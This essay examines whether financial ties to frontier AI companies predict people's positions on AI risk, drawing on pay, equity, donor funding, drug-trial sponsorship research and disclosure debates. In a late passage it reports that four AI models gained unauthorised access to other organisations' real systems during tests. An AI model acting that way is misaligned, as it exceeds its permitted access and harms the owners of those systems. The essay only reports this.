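# Money, fear and opinion in the AI safety debate: whether company ties predict which side people take, and what staff risk by speaking out

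## Financial ties, positions and what it means for one to predict the other

A handful of companies, known as frontier AI companies or labs, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a public dispute has grown over whether their work could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and what governments should do about it. Many of the people arguing have a financial stake in the outcome. Some draw a salary from a lab or own shares in one, and others run non-profits that depend on donations from technology billionaires. Each side accuses the other of taking positions that serve its funders.

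Many of the people who warn about frontier AI also build it. Most of those warning come from inside the companies, from academia or from both, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the overlap to a 1990s mailing list where Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants AI development to stop, wrote alongside Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave DeepMind its first major investment. Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI five years later because they feared what Hassabis might do with the technology, and in 2021 seven OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI to take safety seriously. So worry about AI has been one reason people build it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a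 global slowdown, and two months later his company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone in his position is speaking from conviction or financial interest.

### Kinds of financial tie

A person or organisation has a financial tie if they gain financially from a frontier AI company or from a donor with a stake in AI. The tie is direct if a person gains from the company without an intermediary.

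Salary is the plainest financial tie. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a "head of preparedness", whose job is to reduce the harms its models do, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Near the top of a company, though, salary is a small part of total pay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amodei's pay package for 2025 was $17.96 million, of which only $654,167 was salary.

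Most of the money is in equity, meaning shares or share-like units. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 240 million shares each. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued each stake at roughly $14 billion, based on the price in the last private funding round. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (KSL) put that commitment at $112 billion at the listing price, which implies that each stake was worth about $20 billion before any giving. The promise weakens the financial tie but doesn't remove it, since a founder who means to give the money to charity still has a reason to want more of it.

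Ordinary staff also hold a lot of equity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options had a paper value of $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, and that about half had vested, meaning that the holders had earned them. Eligible holders could transfer only up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company's annual results, so the financial tie lasts for at least months after the listing. Some people still have a tie after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, put about $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the employer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

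Some direct ties involve no cash. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, takes no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", meaning free access to models that the companies normally charge for. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave this free access as an example. At the time, METR was willing to accept donations from individual lab employees within limits, but it now refuses them. Fees for services can also be a tie. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, a regulator, and the same contract with a lab would be a direct tie.

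Political donations create financial ties to the candidates who benefit from them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, founded Leading the Future with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It is a super PAC, an American political fund that may spend without limit on campaigns. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), it backs candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who want regulation. Anthropic now leads an effort to match that spending, so candidates on both sides of the regulation debate may have money from the AI industry behind them.

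Indirect ties, which pass through a donor, are harder to judge. Epoch AI is a research non-profit that studies trends in AI. Its *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. An Epoch researcher does not obviously gain when Anthropic's shares rise. The couple moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a New York Times report that Jacobine (2026) reproduces in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, though their spokesman would not name the non-profit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* noted that Coefficient Giving's chief executive has written that the shares did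 not go to his organisation. Moskovitz also told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A grantee eager to please him would presumably say the same, which a shareholder would be unlikely to welcome.

One person can have several ties at once. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Her declared holding includes share awards in his name. Writers on the dispute have ties as well. Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving funds his employer, a centre for AI journalism. Each of these people has a conflict of interest, meaning that private gain could bias their judgement, whether or not it does.

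### Four questions instead of two sides

Commentators do not agree on how many camps there are. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counted doomsayers, reformers who care about present harms, and warriors who talk about China. Three years later Texas Public Radio needed six headings, and warned that the debate "is not a simple clash between two opposing sides". Camps are a poor thing to measure anyway, because people in one camp disagree and people in different camps make common cause. A person's position is easier to pin down as what he or she says in public about a stated question. Four questions do most of the dividing:

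- How likely is a catastrophe?
- Should governments impose binding rules on frontier AI?
- Should development slow down?
- Should companies release model weights openly? (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, and the maker cannot take it back.)

A person's position on one AI question, such as regulation, often doesn't predict their position on another, such as whether to slow development. A New York Times map of the dispute, which appears in Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, gives many examples. Sundar Pichai of Google has said for years that AI is too important not to regulate well, but he wants guardrails without a slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backs both "deliberate pacing" and an open ecosystem. Alexandr Wang co-wrote a strategy paper describing superintelligence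 as the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb, yet he leads Meta's effort to build advanced AI. His employer, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes rules that would slow American releases and regards broad access as the safeguard, but has signalled that Meta may keep its most powerful future models closed. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, wants a slower pace and a national regulator, and his part of the right worries mostly about jobs, children and the power of technology companies.

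Even the camps that dislike each other most agree on some questions. The forum post *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* points out that people who fear extinction and people who cheer AI on both expect very rapid progress, while realists doubt it. Positions also change over time. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models. He had softened that position by mid-2025, and in September 2026 he agreed that it may be time to slow down. He had a stake in the industry throughout, so having one does not by itself explain the changes.

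Whether money predicts opinion depends partly on which opinion is measured. Pichai's Google salary goes with caution if he is classified by his answer on regulation, but with the opposite if he is classified by his answer on slowing down. It is also unclear which answer a financial tie favours. Schneier on Security argued that expensive rules would protect the leading companies from start-ups. If so, people with a share in a big lab have a reason to want regulation, while investors in small companies have a reason to oppose it. Anyone testing the link has to say beforehand which answer a given tie should produce, because otherwise any result will fit the claim.

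### What it means to predict

A tie predicts a position if knowing people's ties helps an observer guess their positions more accurately. This can be a much weaker relationship than it sounds, as an invented example shows. A survey asks 200 people, half of whom have ties to frontier AI companies, whether they favour binding limits on AI.

| | Favour limits | Oppose limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
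| With ties | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Without ties | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| All | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The gap between the two groups is 20 percentage points, but knowing who has ties doesn't help an observer guess individual answers. Without that information, the best guess is "opposes" for all 200 people, which is right 120 times. With it, "opposes" is still the best guess for the 100 people with ties, and is right 70 times. For the 100 without ties, either guess is right 50 times, so the total is still 120.

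Knowing about ties would have improved the guesses if most people in one group had favoured limits and most in the other had opposed them. Had 60 of the people without ties favoured limits, guessing "opposes" for everyone would have been right about 110 people, and using the ties would have raised that to 130. In the original example, the 20-point gap between the groups still helps an observer who gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses. An observer who doesn't know about ties should give everyone a 40% chance of favouring limits, while one who does can give 30% to people with ties and 50% to the rest. This lowers the Brier score, a standard measure of error that averages the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), from 0.24 to 0.23, an improvement of about 4%.

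Guessing people's ties from their opinions works slightly better in this table than the reverse, though not well. An observer who guesses "has ties" for every opponent of limits and "no ties" for every supporter is right 120 times, compared with 100 for blind guessing. But the guess is wrong for 50 of the 120 opponents, who have no ties.

### Selection and influence

If the gap is real, it could come from selection or influence. Selection means people with certain views take certain jobs or money, so the view comes before the tie. Influence means the tie changes what a person believes or says.

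Selection and influence could each produce exactly the table above. In the selection case, 80 of the 200 people favour limits before any of them has a tie. The labs then hire 100 people, and supporters of limits are less keen to go, so 30 of the 80 join, along with 70 of the 120 opponents. Nobody changes their mind. In the influence case, 100 of the 200 favour limits at the start, and the labs hire by lottery, so that 50 of the 100 recruits are supporters. Over the next few years, 20 of those 50 adopt their employer's view, or find it prudent to say that they have.

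Selection and influence differ only in what the table leaves out. Under selection, 80 people favoured limits beforehand, compared with 100 under influence. If the ties disappeared, selection implies that nobody would change their view, while influence implies that up to 20 people might change back. Making people sell their shares could therefore be a sensible remedy under influence but a pointless one under selection.

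Selection and influence can also cancel out, which is a serious worry in a field where many people joined labs because they were afraid of AI. If 70 of the 100 recruits had favoured limits when they arrived and 20 of them changed their minds, a later survey would find 50 supporters among people with company ties and 50 among those without. The survey would show no gap, even though influence was just as strong as before.

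Several kinds of evidence could separate them. The simplest is a dated statement from before the tie. According to Astral Codex Ten, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity in 2013, eight years before Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that his fear did not come from Anthropic, but much weaker evidence on whether his stake in the company has affected his view of how fast a lab should go.

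Researchers could also compare what the same person says before and after joining a company, leaving it or selling shares in it. But people seldom leave at random. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that the engineer Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because he had already concluded that AI was progressing too fast. Enough departures like his would leave a less worried staff behind, even if no employer changed anyone's mind.

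Better evidence would come from financial ties that vary for reasons unrelated to opinion. When a funder scores applications and sets a cutoff, applicants just above and just below it probably held similar views beforehand, but only those above it got the money. Vesting dates and the staged release of Anthropic shares follow a calendar, so if people spoke more frankly just after such a date, that would suggest the money had been holding them back. It would be weaker evidence about their beliefs, since people know the date in advance and can wait for it. For belief, the most useful comparison is between what the same staff say under their names and what they say anonymously.

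### When speaking has a price

That last comparison matters because people's public positions may not reflect what they believe. Mowshowitz, a commentator who is alarmed about AI, notes that interviews with lab employees about extinction risk tend to feature former staff. He attributes this to companies discouraging current staff from talking, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission.

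Silence alone can produce the numbers in the invented table, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 lab employees split evenly on binding limits. All 50 opponents speak freely, but 29 of the 50 supporters decide that speaking up is not worth the trouble. The public record then contains 71 people, of whom 21 favour limits, about 30%, the same share as in the table. Pressure could also run the other way. A researcher at a non-profit whose donors fear catastrophe may keep quiet about doubting it.

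What people say varies with the audience. Six weeks after Amodei's public call to slow down, Anthropic filed its prospectus for investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and judged that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Neither the prospectus nor Amodei's call shows clearly what the leadership believes, because lawyers write prospectuses with liability in mind and chief executives write essays to persuade.

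A statement that goes against the speaker's own interests is better evidence of sincerity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. He had worked there for four months, and his shares would have begun to vest at six, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He has kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and when a Stanford professor asked why, he answered, "I like money, bro." His position still goes against his remaining financial interest, since a slowdown would probably reduce OpenAI's value. Neither his case nor the 30 supporters with ties in the table refutes a general tendency for ties to predict positions. Because few people resign in public, Coxon's sincerity is also a poor guide to what the colleagues who stayed believe.

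## The view that company money shapes what people say

People who think that company money shapes opinion can accept that Coxon and most of the colleagues he left behind are sincere. They claim that people who depend on a company tend to arrive honestly at views that suit it. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that industry funding distorts academic work whether or not the funder means it to, because researchers who need grants adjust to what funders will support.

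Company money could bias researchers' answers, so that a funded researcher reaches a conclusion more favorable to the company than an unfunded one would from the same evidence. It could also bias which questions get studied, so that every published answer is honest but nobody does the studies that would be inconvenient for the company. Medicine has good evidence of biased answers, but in AI research nearly all the evidence so far concerns the choice of questions.

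### Drug trials

Medicine is the best place to look for evidence because thousands of trials test much the same thing, whether a product works, and most reports name the funder. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and colleagues. The review examined 75 papers that compare industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

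Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, the first ratio would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

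Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of the standard checks, such as random allocation of patients, and better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who got the treatment, so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Bero listed other ways sponsors can influence findings, including how they frame the question, which results they report and how they "spin" the conclusions. Framing is part of choosing the question, since a company can get an accurate but flattering result by testing its drug against a weak rival. Selection may also explain part of the gap, if companies mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising.

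A smaller finding in the same review is the clearest sign of biased answers. In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the results less often than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83. A better product can't account for this difference, because researchers draw their conclusions after they have the data. Only six papers support the figure, though.

The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those funded partly by industry.

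Some fields show no clear effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgery, five of which found a link between industry money and positive results. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reports no significant link across 67 trials of additives to infant formula. But 32 of the 40 industry trials were positive (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 that declared other funding (64%). The ratio of 1.26 is almost exactly Cochrane's, and 11 trials are too few to distinguish it from chance, so the infant-formula result is weak evidence against a sponsorship effect.

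Supporters of this view argue that if funding can bias experts who must follow a drug trial's protocol, it should bias people more when they are only giving an opinion about AI. That is plausible, but a drug company often designs the trial, holds the data and helps write the paper. An AI lab has no such control over what its engineers say at a conference, or over a professor who once took a grant.

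### The tobacco comparison

In 1954, after press reports linked smoking to lung cancer and sales fell, American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They set up a research fund, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

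Much of this research was good science. The industry mostly influenced which questions scientists asked, and could let them answer honestly. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that most of the money went to subjects other than the effects of smoking on health. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive and funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Outsiders learned the motive only through litigation in 1998.

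Abdalla and Abdalla asked whether technology companies could do the same. They searched the websites and published CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
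| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The figure for ethics researchers matters most for this dispute, and it equals the figure for AI researchers in general, so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists. The share of ethics researchers with company funding could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 whose funding is unknown had any, to 71%, if all of them did. Under a looser definition that includes past jobs, internships and funding during a doctorate, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had a tie.

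All of these numbers measure exposure to company money. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so they have no evidence of biased answers, and they say they can't prove any intent to influence. Their most direct evidence of pressure on answers is a leaked instruction from Google telling its own staff scientists to "strike a positive tone". They also concede that the comparison with tobacco is polarising and imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and linking a death to a cigarette is much easier than linking damage to a democracy to an algorithm. Still, Google itself has used this kind of argument, questioning a campaign group's work on the ground that Oracle, a rival, was paying for it.

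### Which questions AI companies study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at what AI companies choose to publish. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate, and sort them by topic.

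The companies concentrated on alignment, which means making a model behave as its makers intend, and on testing models before release. Universities did far more work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses of AI, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. These words appeared in 4% of all the company papers on generative AI and 6% of the academic ones.

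The gap is small and varies by subject, and academics neglected these subjects too. Misinformation came up in about 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of academic ones, but errors such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) came up in 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of academic ones. Customers complain about hallucinations, so a company has a commercial reason to study them, whereas misinformation mostly hurts other people. Persuasion and flattery had about equal shares in both groups, though we would expect companies to neglect them too if money shaped their research. Safety and reliability made up 16% of company research and 12% of academic research, so companies don't seem to avoid the subject as a whole.

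This evidence only concerns which questions researchers study. Strauss and colleagues didn't check whether company researchers reach softer conclusions than academics on the same topic. They attribute the pattern to both commercial incentives and a philosophy that prioritizes catastrophic risk from the model itself, which many researchers may have held before any company paid them. Their count also can't include work the companies didn't publish, and they note signs that Google DeepMind has been publishing less for competitive reasons.

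*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) makes a more sweeping claim, that people should be sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. This argument, made in the introduction, draws on earlier work in the sociology of technology, which suggests that those closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. That work is about distance from the technology rather than financial stakes, and an engineer at a lab is both very close to the technology and well paid. The paper's own evidence is a survey of 4,260 AI researchers. It found some differences between types of employer but didn't compare people by shares or grants, so it can't show whether a financial stake biases anyone's answers.

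### Shares, careers, access and colleagues

The mechanism people mention first is share value, but one employee's remark rarely moves the price. An employee with $3 million in equity would lose $600,000, enough to care about, if the company's value fell by 20%. Even if an interview had a one in 1,000 chance of causing that fall, the expected cost to the speaker would be $600.

If half the equity has yet to vest, and the interview adds five percentage points to the chance of losing the job and the unvested shares with it, the expected cost is 5% of $1.5 million, or $75,000, before counting salary. These probabilities are invented, but the added chance of losing the job would have to be 125 times smaller for this cost to equal the expected loss from a lower valuation. Ordinary staff therefore have a much stronger personal incentive to keep their jobs than to protect the valuation.

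Suspicion that share prices influence what people say makes more sense for chief executives than for engineers. A founder with a $14 billion stake would lose $2.8 billion if its value fell 20%, so even a one in 1,000 chance of causing that fall has an expected cost of $2.8 million. What founders say is also more likely to move investors and legislators.

These calculations apply to what people say, and beliefs may work differently. An employee with $3 million in shares would presumably like to think that the company is doing good. Because one employee's opinion has so little effect on the company, holding too favorable a view does that person almost no harm.

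People outside the companies also have careers to consider. A professor who may want a grant from a lab next year, or a job there for a student, has a reason to be tactful about the lab now.

Companies can also influence researchers who take no money from them, by controlling access to their AI systems. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that critical research on these systems is close to impossible unless the companies, which guard them as trade secrets, give researchers access. Strauss and colleagues add that companies often want to approve what academic partners publish. A researcher who expects to need access again may lose it by embarrassing the company, and this applies to METR, which receives free tokens, as much as to a university partner.

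The social mechanism is the hardest to test. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that repeated, pleasant contact with a company's way of seeing things leads people to adopt it without noticing. Someone whose colleagues, friends and reading all come from the same few companies will tend to absorb their assumptions, and will experience this as learning, which it sometimes is. When an engineer joins a lab, sees its safety work up close and becomes less worried, the lab has influenced their opinion, but the change is bias only if it came from their surroundings and not from finding out something true.

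### When staff become donors

Company money can also reach people who have never dealt with the company. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that a supposedly independent United Nations panel on AI has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the panel has assessed. Such ties are a conflict of interest, but they don't show that the panel assessed any company leniently.

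The larger worry is that many of Anthropic's staff intend to give their wealth away, partly to organisations that work on AI safety. Some of those organisations evaluate Anthropic or advise governments on how to regulate it. One per cent of what the founders alone have pledged would be about 49 times Epoch AI's grant from Coefficient Giving.

On this view, donors can influence what organisations say without asking for anything in return. Donors give to work they find sensible, and people who have spent years at Anthropic will probably favour work that lets Anthropic carry on. Their money would help groups that test models or improve alignment to grow, but not groups that want to stop frontier development. An organisation that depends on such donors would gradually lose the ability to say that Anthropic should be constrained. That would be a problem even if the company were behaving well and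 every researcher were honest, because the ability matters most when the company stops behaving well.

In 2026 one critic turned this worry into three predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding of AI safety non-profits.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than average.
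- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial government or other non-industry money.

The critic also said the worry would be refuted if more than half of safety funding came from outside the industry and funded research led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The critic deserves credit for making predictions in advance, which most people in this dispute don't do, but the three differ in value. The first measures dependence, which could be high without anyone changing a conclusion. It also lacks a baseline, since the critic didn't know the current share. The second is the most informative, though slower growth could also mean that donors disagree with those groups on the merits. The third is a poor test because METR refuses donations from lab employees, so slower growth could result from that policy. A stronger test would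 be to follow the same organisations over time and check whether they soften their recommendations after receiving the money.

The donors also may not act as a bloc. Anthropic's thousands of staff have different opinions, and some may fund its critics. Governments now pay for AI safety institutes, and older foundations have entered the field, so groups that fall out with Anthropic's donors may be able to get money elsewhere.

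### What disclosure can correct

In mid-2026 two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors declare their ties to industry. AI companies employ some philosophers, including Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind, according to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, which also reports suspicions of "ethics-washing". Many more have grants, fellowships or consulting work. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) wrote that disclosure norms in their field are "basically non-existent". Cambridge University Press is an exception, since its *Publishing ethics* policy already requires authors to declare financial, professional, contractual and personal relationships that could matter.

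Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) reproduces the letter's list of requested disclosures, which runs from jobs, consultancies, grants and investments to unpaid advice, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with company employees. About 170 people had signed the letter when O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons.

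Some of the objections came from philosophers with ties of their own. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, was happy to disclose it but asked what would come next, since some medical journals went on to refuse tobacco-funded papers. Callender replied that the letter was a request for transparency, not for cutting ties. Patrick Lin signed the letter but worried about the burden of disclosure. He doubted he could work out who had sponsored every conference trip he had made in 20 years, and he asked why journals shouldn't also require authors to disclose religious and political commitments, since these can bias research too. O'Connor answered that companies get involved in research systematically, often to protect a dangerous product.

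Victor Kumar, who is enthusiastic about AI and has taken no industry money, made a more basic objection in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026). He accepts disclosure but thinks the letter has the main bias backwards. Most work in AI ethics is critical of AI, he argues, partly because journals prefer articles that find problems and grants go to people who can describe them. He adds that academics have their own grievance, because chatbots have made their teaching harder and threaten their status. In his view, a few enthusiasts with company funding would make the literature more balanced. Callender answered that biased work can be influential without being in the majority. Most funding for research establishing that smoking causes cancer came from public and non-profit sources, but the tobacco industry's minority of studies still had an outsized effect in legislatures and the press.

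Kumar and Callender could both be right, because Kumar is counting articles, while Callender is concerned with which articles politicians hear about. A declaration of interests at the end of a paper would help with Callender's concern if it were presented along with the paper at a hearing. It would not address a career incentive to criticise AI, which no declaration form covers.

Disclosure helps most when readers can't see the choices behind a result, such as which data a scientific paper leaves out. Kumar concedes that philosophers can make similar choices, such as giving weak objections several pages and strong ones a sentence. A reader who knows about a grant can check for this, but can't work out how much to discount the argument, or tell whether the money changed the author's view or the author accepted it because of a view they already held.

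Disclosure also cannot correct a skewed choice of questions or findings. Suppose a product is harmful and 100 honest studies each have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. About 20 will miss it. A company that publicises those 20 and gives their authors more money has misled the public, even though every study was honest and every author declared the funding. Abdalla and Abdalla conclude that disclosure only signals that a problem exists, and they favour "sequestration", which means ending or sharply cutting the relationships. In AI, that would greatly hinder research, because the companies control access to the systems researchers need to study.

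Disclosure rules also need enforcing, and TranspariMED (2017) noted that medical journals often fail to apply their own requirements to state the sponsor's role. Still, most trial reports name their funders, so researchers could sort thousands of them by source of money and measure how their results differed. The AI dispute lacks comparable declarations. When Abdalla and Abdalla tried to sort computer science professors the same way, they could not clearly establish the source of funding for 118 of the 267.

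## The view that warnings of catastrophe serve companies and donors

Other critics think money pushes people towards alarm instead. In their view, AI executives warn about extinction because it is good for business, and non-profits repeat the warnings because their donors want to hear them. The idea spread mainly on the left, and Republicans such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance have since taken up versions of it.

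Critics often run together three claims about the companies, which Astral Codex Ten separates:

- Hype: talk of extinction advertises the product, since software that could kill everyone must be clever enough to run a business.
- Regulatory capture: fear leads to rules that only large companies can afford, which protects them from competitors.
- Distraction: the more people talk about extinction, the less they talk about the harm AI already does.

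Astral Codex Ten calls all three "clearly false". Each needs a separate test, though, because a company could use fear to sell software without wanting regulation, or the reverse.

### Danger as advertising

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos to the public, because the model was too good at finding security flaws in software. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, endorsed an explanation by Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who wrote that "wildly overwrought claims" had driven the AI industry from the start. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings also promote the technology as extraordinarily powerful. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, described newspaper reports that Anthropic had called for a pause as "a lot of free marketing".

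Sam Altman has made the same accusation against Anthropic. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers selected customers a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic is his main competitor, so he has a conflict of interest too.

The Mythos case is good evidence for the hype claim because, in cybersecurity, the ability that makes a model dangerous is nearly the same one that makes it useful. A model that finds security flaws for criminals can also find them for a bank. Anthropic gave access to 11 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and its warning served as an advertisement to every other large company. The hype claim is weaker for warnings of extinction, because a bank has no use for a model that escapes human control.

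Some of the exaggeration also came from outside the company. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised a commentator for going well beyond what Anthropic had claimed about Mythos. In one test, the model fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time after Anthropic removed two bugs that the model could exploit. But the warnings about hacking look less like salesmanship now than they did in April. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company has since disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests.

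The fear of AI catastrophe began outside the AI companies, so they did not invent it to sell products. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited researchers in the field, now give similar warnings and have no AI company to promote. They aren't a representative sample of researchers, and Yann LeCun, who is about as eminent, disagrees with them. None of this rules out companies profiting from the fear.

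If talk of extinction sold AI, we would also expect most companies that sell AI to join in, but most of the biggest have played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. Nvidia's value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT came out. Zuckerberg evidently thought alarm was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

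A defender of the hype claim could answer that Facebook and Amazon already had customers, whereas a new lab needed to attract investors and engineers. The best example is Altman, who joked in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. By November 2023, when OpenAI no longer needed the attention, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. He seems to have used fear to raise support and dropped it once it became inconvenient.

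It also looks like someone who was sincerely worried and came under pressure from investors and lawyers. In both versions, alarm had become a disadvantage by 2023, so it can't have been good advertising by then. The purely opportunistic version is also hard to reconcile with September 2026, when Altman agreed that it might be time to slow down. That month OpenAI held back a new model after poor results in safety tests, and Altman signalled that the company would not go ahead with its planned stock market listing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

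Critics sometimes cite the same statement as evidence for opposite conclusions. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published his estimate of the risk of extinction shortly before the company's listing. Commentators called this either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It can't have been both, and Hubinger was repeating what leading figures had said for years.

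People can think the danger is imaginary without accepting that the warnings are hype. The computer scientist Cal Newport regards superintelligence as a fairy tale, and in *Dear AI Companies* he calls the labs' warnings "doom trolling" and "a choice". But in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he writes that talking to people connected to the labs has persuaded him that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. He accepts that pressure to list on the stock market may also play a part.

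### Rules that only large companies can afford

LeCun has long accused AI executives of spreading fear to capture regulators. This accusation depends on the fact that regulation often has a fixed cost, which is a larger share of a small company's revenue. A safety law that cost every developer $20 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, which Mowshowitz notes was about $35 billion in the year to September 2026. The same law would take half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $40 million. Altman suggested that Anthropic's warnings also help to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few supposedly trustworthy people.

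Legislators can avoid this problem by exempting small developers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed binding safety duties on frontier developers, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Start-ups training cheaper models would have been exempt.

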